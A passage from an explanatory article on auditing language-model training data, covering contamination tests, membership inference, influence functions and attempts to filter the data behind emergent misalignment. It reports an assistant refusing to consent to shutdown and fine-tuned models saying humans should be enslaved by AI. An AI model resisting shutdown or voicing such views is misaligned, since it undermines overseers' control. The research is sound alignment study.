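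With about 1,000 passages, this gave p-values below 0.1 for every part of Pythia's training data that the researchers tried, and above 0.5 when neither set was in the training data. The 0.1 threshold is lenient, and the method needs losses, which the researchers expect a court or regulator to obtain. Others have tried to avoid using losses. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect data and measures how much its output changes on the rest. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also uses only text, but can fail if the developer used less than half of the dataset.

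### Has the model trained on the test?

Testing whether a benchmark was in the training data does not always require non-members. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses the fact that the order of questions in a benchmark is usually arbitrary. There is no reason to expect a model to assign the published order a higher probability than other orders unless it trained on the file, in which case it may have partly memorised that order.

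The investigator computes the log-probability of the whole file in its published order and in, say, 99 random orders. If the published order scores highest, the p-value is 1/100. A much smaller p-value would require far more shuffles, so the researchers also developed a faster version. It cuts the file into about 50 pieces, compares each piece's log-probability in the published order with its average across shuffled orders, and tests whether the average difference is above zero.

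To check the method, they trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on data that included ten benchmarks of roughly 500 to 1,500 questions. For the three benchmarks that appeared once, the p-values were 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48, so the test did not detect any of them. For those that appeared ten times or more, the p-values were below 10^-10. Detection became reliable when a benchmark appeared about four times.

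They then tested four public models on eight benchmarks. They found hints of mild contamination on MMLU, and the only other notable result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, which is borderline after so many tests. The method can't detect a model that trained on the questions in a different order, or on the web pages the questions came from. It can also give false alarms if the published order isn't arbitrary, for example because the questions are numbered. The researchers therefore ask benchmark creators to shuffle their questions before publishing.

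We can know that a benchmark is contaminated without knowing what the model would otherwise have scored. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers deliberately add some test questions to the training data at known rates. They can then measure how much memorisation raises the score on those questions and use this to correct the overall score. In simulations, the corrected scores were closer to the true scores than the uncorrected ones were.

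### Can anyone prove membership?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that the usual attacks cannot prove that a company trained a model on a given text. A proof needs a known false-positive rate, meaning the chance that the test would flag this text if the company had trained the same model without it. Measuring that rate would require retraining the model, which outsiders lack the data and money to do. Testing the existing model on other texts does not give this rate, because this text might be unusually predictable for reasons unrelated to training on it.

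They also object to dataset inference. Finished chapters are more polished than drafts, so a model may predict them better even if it trained on neither. Publishing a text also leads other people to write about it online. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the novels would still give the published version a lower loss than a version that used the other name, because it would have trained on reviews, fan fiction and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter.

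Their main solution is to randomise before publication. An author could hide a random nine-digit code in a web page, where people are unlikely to read or copy it. A model that wasn't trained on the page would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking that code among the 1,000 most probable of the billion possible codes. As with the shuffle in the palimpsest test, this bound doesn't depend on how the company trained the model, as long as the code didn't influence anything else in the training data. Zhang and colleagues also accept as evidence statistical watermarks added before publication and word-for-word reproduction of a long, distinctive passage.

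The argument is convincing if the goal is strict proof, and Banaei and colleagues' results on held-out arXiv papers show that the worry about related texts is realistic. But an auditor deciding whether to ask for a developer's records doesn't need proof, and could reasonably act on a large difference between well-matched collections. The randomisation also has to happen before the texts are published, so it can't help with hazardous papers that are already online.

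### What a negative result can certify

A negative result is strong evidence that a text was absent from the training data only if the test would probably have detected it had it been there. Plain loss and Min-K% flag texts that were in the training data barely more often than texts that weren't, so a developer's report that these scores found no hazardous papers is almost no evidence that the papers were absent.

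A collection test can do much better. Under the conditions of the OLMo 2 experiment, a test with 30 matched pairs would miss only about 1% of the collections that had been in the mid-training data. An auditor could treat a negative result from such a test as good evidence that a collection wasn't in that data, if they had a close reference model and comparable papers that were definitely not in it. Documents from the much longer first stage of training could be harder to detect, since the model has had more time to forget them. Oren and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own negative results. They conclude only that the models probably hadn't trained on most of the benchmarks more than two to ten times, which leaves open whether they had trained on them once.

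An auditor could measure the test's sensitivity directly if the developer agreed to add some randomly chosen, harmless documents of the same kind to the training data. If the test detected those documents but not the hazardous ones, the negative result would be much stronger evidence that the hazardous ones were not in the training data.

Even a very sensitive test covers only the texts the auditor thought to check, in roughly the form the auditor has. Banaei and colleagues inserted some papers into the training data as LaTeX source, then measured the loss on text extracted from PDFs of the same papers. The effect was only about 35% as large as when the formats matched. Training on a paraphrase or summary might have an even smaller effect, but could still teach the model the dangerous information. Even if an auditor shows that certain papers were absent from the training data, the model may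 still know how to make a virus more contagious, because it could have learned the same facts from other texts.

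## How is a behaviour traced back to training examples?

A text can be in the training data without affecting the model's behaviour. Data attribution is an attempt to estimate how the model would have behaved without that text. The behaviour has to be measured as a number, such as the log-probability of a harmful reply or the loss on a test question.

The direct way to find out how a document affects a model's behaviour is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models. Testing each document in a training set of a million would take a million training runs, and testing every pair would take about 500 billion more. Attribution methods estimate the results of those runs without doing them.

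### The influence function

Suppose training finds the weights that minimise the average loss over *N* examples. To study one example, *z*, we give its loss a small extra weight, ε:

objective = average loss + ε × loss on *z*

Each example already has a weight of 1/*N* in the average, so setting ε to −1/*N* removes *z*, and setting it to 1/*N* adds a second copy. At the best weights for any given ε, the gradient of the objective is zero:

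gradient of the average loss + ε × gradient of the loss on *z* = 0

As ε rises slightly from zero, the second term grows at a rate of *g*, the gradient of the loss on *z*. To keep the total at zero, the weights have to move so that the first term changes at a rate of −*g*. The curvature matrix *H*, or Hessian, gives the rate at which each entry of the average loss's gradient changes with each weight. If the weights move at a rate of *v*, the first term changes at a rate of *Hv*. So *Hv* = −*g*, and *v* = −*H*⁻¹*g*.

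If the behaviour we care about has the gradient *b*, it changes at a rate of *b* · *v*. This rate is the influence of *z*:

influence = −*b* · *H*⁻¹*g*

Multiplying the influence of a training example *z* by −1/*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples, predicts the effect of removing *z*. Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017.

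A simple example is a model with one weight, θ, which is its prediction for every number in the data: 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on each number *x* is ½(θ − *x*)², so training sets θ to the mean, 4. The behaviour is θ itself, so *b* = 1. The gradient of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the curvature of the average loss is 1. The influence of the 10 is therefore 6, and removing it should change θ by 6 × (−1/4) = −1.5, to 2.5. Retraining without the 10 would actually set θ to 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

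The prediction is wrong because the influence is a slope at ε = 0, and the true relationship, θ = (4 + 10ε) / (1 + ε), is a curve. The slope works well for small changes:

| Share of the 10's weight removed | Predicted θ | True θ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| 50% | 3.25 | 3.14 |
| 100% | 2.50 | 2.00 |

The formula keeps the curvature at 1, but removing one of four examples reduces it to 0.75, and −1.5 / 0.75 gives the correct change of −2. With 1,000 examples, the formula would give 99.9% of the true change. The error returns if we remove a large share of the data at once. The formula predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the individual effects. For the 3 and the 10 together, it predicts 2.75, but the true answer is 1.5.

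The curvature matters much more when there are many weights, because the rest of the data constrain some weights more tightly than others. Suppose a model has two weights with curvatures of 1 and 100, and the behaviour's gradient is (1, 1). Example A has the gradient (2, 0) and example B has (0, 10). Multiplying the gradients without the curvature gives 2 for A and 10 for B, which makes B look five times as influential. Dividing by the curvature gives 2 for A and 0.1 for B, so A is 20 times as influential as B.

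Dividing by the curvature also keeps the result the same when weights are arbitrarily rescaled, which can reorder gradients. If we rewrite a model so that one weight is a tenth of its old size, both gradients become ten times larger for that weight, so their product becomes 100 times larger. The curvature also becomes 100 times larger, so dividing by it cancels the change.

### EK-FAC: approximating the curvature

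Neural networks violate the assumptions behind this derivation. Many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well, so no single one is best, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a modified curvature matrix that is never negative in any direction, and adds a small constant called damping. Without damping, the predicted movement would be enormous in directions that the data barely constrain.

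After these changes, the formula no longer estimates the effect of retraining from scratch, but how the trained weights would shift if *z* counted a little more, with a penalty for moving far from the current weights and outputs. Grosse and colleagues tested their estimates against this more local shift and left open how well it reflects real training.

The other difficulty is size. For a model with 52 billion weights, the largest they studied, the curvature matrix would have about 2.7 × 10^21 entries. EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, makes the calculation possible in three steps:

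1. It ignores curvature between layers, which leaves one block per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block still has 16 trillion entries.
2. It approximates each block by combining two small matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and one describing how the gradients at its outputs do. In this example, they have 1 million and 16 million entries.
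3. It uses the two matrices to find 4 million directions in which the layer's weights can move, then measures the curvature along each one from sampled gradients. To apply the inverse, it expresses a gradient in these directions and divides each entry by its curvature plus the damping.

The researchers do this once per model. For each behaviour, they then compute *H*⁻¹*b* and multiply it by the gradient of every candidate document. Getting those gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars. They sometimes considered only the 10,000 documents that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this can miss documents related in meaning but not in wording. At other times they compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory, then compared each document's gradient with all of them at once.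 Even so, they could search only part of the corpus.

They also left out the attention layers. In a much smaller model, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that attention weights made up 25% of the weights analysed and contributed 14.5% of the total influence. Bayesian influence functions, covered in a later section, use perturbed weights instead of inverting the curvature matrix.

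The best-known result, from Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), concerns an AI assistant that refused to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. In the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential passage was from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and another described a man struggling to survive in a desert. The English passages still had influence when the researchers translated the exchange into Korean and Turkish, and this effect was considerably stronger in larger models. But influence fell to nearly zero when a passage mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order from the query.

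These findings suggested that larger models generalise from meaning more than from wording, and that the assistant's refusal imitated stories rather than coming from sophisticated planning. But nobody had retrained the large models without the passages to see whether the reply changed, so the evidence was mainly that the passages looked relevant.

### TracIn and TRAK: cheaper gradient comparisons

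TracIn, introduced in 2020, leaves out the curvature. It multiplies the example's gradient by the behaviour's gradient and by the learning rate (the size of the training steps) at each of several saved checkpoints, then adds up the results. This is simple, but it assumes that later training doesn't change the effect of an earlier step.

TRAK, from 2023, keeps a form of curvature but first shrinks each gradient to perhaps a few thousand numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix. This projection approximately preserves the products between gradients and makes the curvature matrix small enough to invert easily. TRAK also treats the model's outputs as if they changed linearly with its weights, and averages the results over several trained models or checkpoints. Averaging can reduce the random variation from a single training run, but it multiplies the number of gradients to compute.

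### Checking predictions against retraining

The linear datamodelling score (LDS) tests whether such estimates predict how a model behaves when it is retrained without some of its training examples. Researchers remove a random 1% of the examples, retrain the model and measure the behaviour. They repeat this with many random subsets, use the attribution method to predict each result, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured results.

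Suppose the predicted losses after four removals are 2.31, 2.30, 2.33 and 2.32, and the real losses are 2.41, 2.35, 2.60 and 2.50. Both sets have the same order, so the LDS is 1, even though the predictions are too low and too close together. The LDS is also a better test of predictions about removing random subsets than about removing the few examples at the top of the list, which an investigator would usually want to remove.

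*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) did far better on this test than earlier methods by calculating the derivative through the whole training run. Suppose, for instance, that a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and trains for two steps, each of which moves the weight halfway to the current example. If the first example is 10 and the second is 2, the weight moves to 5 and then to 3.5. Without the first example, it would stay at 0 and then move to 1, so the first example adds 2.5 to the final weight.

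TracIn would credit it with 5, the distance the weight moved in the first step, because TracIn ignores the second step pulling the weight back. MAGIC works backwards through the steps. The second step halves any earlier change, so MAGIC multiplies the 5 by ½ and gets the correct answer, 2.5. In a real model, it repeats this for every step and every weight. This requires the model's exact state at each step, so MAGIC stores some states and recomputes the others.

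When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the training examples, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they had fine-tuned on instructions. The best earlier method reached about 0.25 on the image classifier, and no earlier method did better than chance on Gemma. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the real losses in absolute terms. The predictions got worse when Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%, as we'd expect from a first-order estimate.

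The researchers used the same starting weights and data order in every retraining run. This made a score near 1 possible, but it also suited MAGIC, which describes one particular run. TRAK averages over models because it is meant to predict what a newly trained model would do on average.

| Method | Main cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Fitting the curvature once, then one gradient per candidate example | Changes are small and local; curvature between layers doesn't matter |
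| TracIn | One gradient per example at each checkpoint | Later training doesn't alter the effect of a step |
| TRAK | One gradient per example for each of several models | Outputs change linearly with the weights; the projection keeps what matters |
| MAGIC | Three to five times the cost of training, for each behaviour | The run can be reproduced exactly; training responds smoothly to small changes in the data |

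MAGIC requires training to be smooth, but with some standard recipes a tiny change in the weight of one example can change the result erratically, so no slope reliably predicts the effect of changing that weight. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps before starting the analysis often fixes this, but the method then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

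MAGIC takes far more compute for hundreds of behaviours than for one, because each needs its own backward pass through training, called a replay. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of replays. The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so one replay can measure a weighted combination of many behaviours. The paper's algorithm, SPELL, chooses the combinations and uses one extra forward pass per replay to estimate how each behaviour relates to what it has measured so far. The table gives the average LDS for 500 behaviours with 1% of the data removed.

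| Replays | Image classifier | Language model with 92 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (exact MAGIC) | 0.909 | 0.995 |
| 100 (SPELL) | 0.454 | 0.545 |
| 50 (SPELL) | 0.335 | 0.393 |

So a fifth of the replays gave about half of the score. A second algorithm, MAGE, estimates the influence values themselves. With 100 replays on the image classifier, its overall error was only 16%, but its LDS was 0.34. The behaviours with the largest influences dominate the overall error, so that error can be low even if MAGE does badly on many of the others.

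### Where exact derivatives stop working

The MAGIC experiment fine-tuned Gemma, and fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tried the method on language models trained from scratch. Half of the training data was web text and half was arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and computer code. The test was 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order that never appeared in training.

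MAGIC's full calculation failed for a model with 86 million weights trained for 30,518 steps. The sensitivity it tracked grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards through training. At 0.45% per step, that compounds to a factor of about 10^59, while the largest number FP32 can represent is about 3 × 10^38. Almost 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the sensitivity during the backward pass made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 with one random seed and 0.168 with another. The researchers retrained on only 12 subsets per seed, too few to distinguish such weak correlations from zero.

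Attribution worked much better over short stretches of training. The researchers took four checkpoints from a model with 152 million weights, continued training from each for 100 steps, and attributed the result only to the data in those steps. The median LDS was 0.99 in three of these windows and 0.86 in the fourth, when the model was just starting to solve the problems. With the smaller model, the score ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps, but was 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. Batch size (the number of examples per step) also mattered, and the experiments didn't fully separate its effect from that of the number of steps.

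An exact derivative can still be a poor predictor of what happens when a training example is removed. Removing the example slightly changes the weights, which changes the effect of every later step, and over thousands of steps the real run can move far from the derivative's straight-line estimate. Using a window avoids this by measuring only how the last 100 steps of data changed a model that had already done most of its learning.

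The same experiment shows that influence estimates can look sensible and still be inaccurate. One method multiplied gradients at a single checkpoint, without using the curvature or the rest of the training run. It ranked arithmetic as helpful for arithmetic and web text as harmful, but its LDS was only between −0.08 and 0.21. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

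### How far the methods agree

If the usual methods measured the same thing, they should rank training examples similarly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion weights. Four methods used gradients, three used the model's internal states, two used separate models that represent texts as lists of numbers, and three counted shared words.

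Rankings of training examples from methods of the same type were moderately correlated at best, and rankings from gradient methods were almost unrelated to those from text similarity. This pattern was similar across models and tasks. Even among gradient methods, rankings from those that use curvature were almost uncorrelated with rankings from those that don't.

Schoenegger and Roth argue that rank correlations understate how much the methods agree. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Between methods of the same type, the accuracy was often above 75%, including for gradient methods whose rankings were almost uncorrelated. They conclude that methods can agree about which of two documents matters more while disagreeing about the whole ranking.

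There is a less encouraging explanation. For each query, the researchers fitted a small predictor that could reverse the first method's order if that worked better. An accuracy of 75% can therefore mean that the two methods put three quarters of the pairs in the same order, or that they put three quarters in opposite orders. If the methods had mostly agreed on every query, their rankings would have been clearly correlated. An average correlation near zero suggests that the rankings were similar for some queries and reversed for others. In that case, it would be risky to replace one method with another that takes less compute.

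Two attribution methods can agree and both be wrong, so Yu, Wang and colleagues built a test with known answers in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). They fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on documents containing invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns, so the model could have learned each fact only from those documents. For a fact taught by *N* documents, they counted how many of those documents a method ranked in its top *N*.

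With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the relevant documents and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found less than 10% and EK-FAC found 45%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents that copied the format of the test question, TRAK found almost none of the relevant ones. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout because the invented names were easy to match.

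Part of the problem was the usual loss, whose gradient on a token is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to that token. Once the model has learned a fact well, the tokens that state it have a *p* close to 1 and add almost nothing to the document's score. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with −log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), whose gradient doesn't have this factor and so is 100 times larger for a token with a *p* of 0.99. They also averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one of the hardest settings, simple gradient multiplication found 1% of the right documents. This rose to 35% with the new loss alone, 30% with only the top ten tokens kept, and 100% with both changes.

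But finding the documents that state a fact is different from predicting what would happen without them. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, so a very low influence for each could be correct. Yu and colleagues also tested the new loss by retraining on another benchmark, where it improved the results of all three methods they tried, by a factor of up to 4.9.

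### What "the cause" means when it varies with the seed

Lee and colleagues also compared the rankings of individual training blocks, each 512 tokens long, between runs. The correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09 when they trained on the same blocks with a different batch size or optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), and between 0.00 and 0.08 with different random seeds. The most influential 5% of blocks in one run overlapped with those in another about as much as they would by chance. Yet within a single short window, the same kind of ranking predicted the effects of retraining almost perfectly.

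Suppose removing a document raises the loss on a question by 0.02 with half of all random seeds and lowers it by 0.02 with the other half. The document has a real effect in any one run, which an exact method can measure, but its average effect across seeds is zero. So "this document caused the behaviour" can mean either that this particular model would have behaved differently without it, with everything else about the run unchanged, or that models trained on this data tend to behave differently when it is removed.

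An investigator who wants to explain what one released model did needs to know how the training examples affected that particular run. This requires the data order, the checkpoints and a training process that can be repeated exactly, and outsiders rarely have any of these. A developer deciding what to leave out of the next model needs the average effect across runs, because the next run will have a different seed and probably a different recipe. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that one could estimate this average by computing exact attributions for many seeds, but each would take as much compute as several training runs.

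Whole categories of data gave more stable results. Worked examples and single facts were consistently over-represented across runs among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, so this alone doesn't show whether a category helps overall. To find out, Lee and colleagues deleted one category at a time and continued training, with three seeds for each.

| Data removed | Average number of problems solved, out of 200 |
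|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |

In all three runs without worked examples, the model solved none of the test problems. It is therefore reasonable to say that the worked examples as a group caused the ability in this experiment, though no single one did. The test problems used the same format as the worked examples, so the models may have needed the examples to learn the format as well as the arithmetic.

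The example with 50 documents teaching one fact has the same structure. Removing all 50 might eliminate the behaviour even if removing one leaves it unchanged, and adding up 50 tiny first-order effects could badly underestimate the total. A developer who wants to prevent a behaviour should therefore often look for a group of similar documents rather than a single one. The most direct way to test whether the group causes the behaviour is to remove it and retrain with several seeds.

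## Does data attribution find the examples that make a model misbehave?

Several groups tested this in 2026 by removing the examples that an attribution method ranked highest, retraining the model and checking whether it behaved better. Much of this work uses emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code began to say things on unrelated subjects such as that humans should be enslaved by AI. Emergent misalignment suits these tests because researchers can produce it easily and know exactly which bad examples they used.

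### Some bad advice does more damage

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, a study from the research group EleutherAI, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and collected ten replies to each. A second AI model scored every reply from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and the researchers counted scores below 3 as misaligned. About 45% of the replies were misaligned. Before the fine-tuning, the second model rated more than 95% of replies as aligned.

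Computing influence requires a gradient for misalignment. Suppose two replies to the same question score 1 and 7. Their average is 4, so the researchers would weight the first reply's gradient by −3 and the second's by +3. Whatever the replies have in common, such as being in English, then largely cancels out. The researchers compared the result with the gradient of each training example. Using EK-FAC to correct for curvature worked only slightly better than simply measuring how closely the two gradients point in the same direction.

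As a baseline, they used WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and replies. It labelled all the bad advice unsafe, so the labels could not rank the examples, and they used its log-probabilities instead. They retrained the model 12 times for each method of choosing which examples to remove.

| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
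| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The ranking clearly contains information, but removing the most influential fifth of the data still left a badly misaligned model because the data was so redundant. Training on a random 5% of it, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full dataset.

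The choice of examples mattered more when the researchers trained on small selections. One selection of 5% of the data gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and another gave only 20%. They also sorted the data by influence and trained a separate model on each tenth. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth gave a rate about 20 percentage points higher, and the least influential gave a rate about 20 points lower. The rate mostly declined across the tenths in between, so the scores carry some information about the middle of the ranking as well as the extremes.

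The rate of bad career advice also fell in models trained on the least influential fifth of the examples, from about 95% to just under 80%. The scores may therefore depend more on how well an example teaches bad advice in general than on any special tendency to spread misalignment to other subjects.

The most influential examples tend to be blatantly bad advice. One tells someone returning to work to explain the gap by claiming to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, which is unhelpful but not sinister. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence, but the ratings correlated only moderately with influence, and selecting data by rating changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence did. They have no convincing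 explanation of what makes an example influential.

Which examples are influential also depends on the model. For the advice about cars, most pairs of models produced rankings that correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, but for career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually worked less well than filtering it with OLMo's own. Rankings from different seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, far above the near-zero correlations Lee and colleagues found between seeds when they trained models from scratch. This suggests that the set of influential examples is more stable in short fine-tuning runs.

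### Influence on a concept

An influence score depends on the text used to represent the behaviour, and that text always contains other content too. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe a misaligned reply about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions linked it to training data about topics such as legal terms and tax relief. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in pretraining in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact. The most influential examples were relevant on average but did not always contain that pattern or fact.

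Kowal and colleagues' solution is to replace the loss on a test reply with the activation of a concept. They take a direction **v** in the model's activations that is associated with a trait such as "evil", and measure how far the activations on a test input point that way:

concept influence of *z* = (gradient of the activation along **v**) · *H*⁻¹ (gradient of the loss on *z*)

The rest is the usual influence formula with the sign flipped. They also derived two approximations that need no gradients and take much less compute. The vector filter takes the dot product of **v** and the activations on a training reply. If **v** is (0.6, 0.8) and the activations are (2, 1), the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The projection difference subtracts from this the score of the reply the model would have given without the training. If that reply scores 1.7, the difference is 0.3, so training on the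 example would probably not change the model much.

| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The times for the two gradient methods leave out the cost of fitting the curvature.

The researchers tested all four methods on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or faulty maths solutions. On every dataset, filtering by Concept Influence had a larger effect on how "evil" the retrained model was than filtering by ordinary influence functions. The methods that needed less compute were competitive when the bad data resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths solutions, whose text doesn't look evil.

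The ranking of the methods changed on real data. Fine-tuning a Qwen model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of conversations that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions once the researchers kept more than 10% of the data, but not when they kept very little.

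Concept Influence requires someone to first find a direction in the activations and decide what it represents, so it isn't purely an output-level statistic. If that interpretation is wrong, the method will accurately trace something other than the intended concept.

### When filtering fails

Except in the OpenAssistant test, the researchers in these experiments had put the bad examples there themselves. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, looked at behaviours that an ordinary fine-tuning dataset seemed to produce. They started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training and fine-tuned it on 25,000 documents from its official dataset. They chose seven behaviours:

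- using bold text
- presenting both sides of an argument
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

The researchers ranked the documents in four ways. EK-FAC used gradients, and another method compared how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on each document and on the behaviour. A probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) scored each document for signs of the behaviour, and Gemini 3 Flash read and rated each document. The researchers then removed the top 10% or 25% of the documents and retrained the model.

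For most behaviours, no method clearly beat removing documents at random. Removing 10% of the data did not make the model validate feelings any less, even though only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with words like "feeling" or "concern". Stripping bold formatting from the training data didn't reduce the share of replies with bold text either. The probe's apparent success with ethical frameworks is weak evidence, because that retrained model had barely become an assistant and scored like the original on every other behaviour too. The one exception was refusal, for which the probe and the language-model judge worked best.

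To check that the methods could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats. For each method, they then removed the 6,000 documents it ranked highest.

| Method | Bad advice removed | Misalignment after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation shifts | 67.6% | 6.1% |
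| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0% |

The judge's success is unsurprising, since bad financial advice is easy to recognise. EK-FAC's result is harder to explain, because it removed more of the bad advice than the activation method did but left twice as much misalignment. It may have missed the most damaging examples. Paulo and colleagues found the opposite on a similar half-and-half mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for EK-FAC, but removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than filtering with WildGuard did.

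The two versions of EK-FAC may have differed in quality. If the scores of good and bad advice followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.917 would put about 84% of the bad advice in the top half, compared with the 70.8% that Rosser and Lee's version found. The misalignment rates in their control also come from only about 800 replies per model, so the gap between EK-FAC and random removal is about one standard error. That is weak evidence that EK-FAC helped.

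### Spread through the data, or already there?

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for the failures on ordinary data. Every document might contribute a little to the behaviour, so that no small group accounts for it. Or the model might have learned the behaviour before fine-tuning, as part of an assistant persona that almost any assistant data would bring out.

Fine-tuning the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, still produced almost all the behaviours, though refusal did not increase. This fits both explanations, because coding answers could contain faint traces of an assistant's style or could bring out an existing persona.

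Other tests support the persona explanation. The mid-trained model gave a usable assistant's answer only 14.5% of the time, and some of its apparent differences from the fine-tuned model disappeared when Rosser and Lee counted only usable answers or started its reasoning with "Okay". They also cut off the official OLMo 3 model's replies just before a behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. It produced most of the behaviours, but not refusal or validating feelings. They then repeated two of the filtering experiments on a version of OLMo 3 without mid-training, which includes a lot of assistant-like data. Filtering worked somewhat better there, as we'd expect if mid-training had taught some of the behaviour.

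If this is right, attribution was applied to the wrong dataset for most of the behaviours, because the examples that taught them would be in the earlier training data, which nobody had ranked or filtered. But this can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning did seem to teach the model to validate feelings, and filtering still mostly failed. The examples that taught this behaviour may be spread across many documents, or the methods may have missed the documents that matter.

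The causal evidence is better for refusal. When Rosser and Lee added the documents most associated with refusal to the coding data, refusal returned. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes a larger experiment with a similar result. After training on 378,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Removing the 30,000 pairs that a probe ranked highest cut this behaviour by 63%. Many of these pairs looked mislabelled, with the harmful reply marked as preferred, and swapping their labels cut the behaviour by 78%. The probe beat a gradient method and a language-model judge at this scale, but both beat the probe when the researchers removed the fewest pairs.

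Rosser and Lee's negative result comes from a small-scale version of the official fine-tuning, using 1% of the dataset and LoRA instead of updating all the weights. The resulting model gave usable answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the official one. Filtering might matter more in a full run, where the model has more opportunity to learn new behaviour.

### Rewriting the influential examples

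*From Reweighting to Rewriting* responds to results like these by arguing that influence functions may find the right examples even when deleting them does little, because deletion is a weak way to change what a model learns. The researchers used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They selected 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking, then deleted those examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers.

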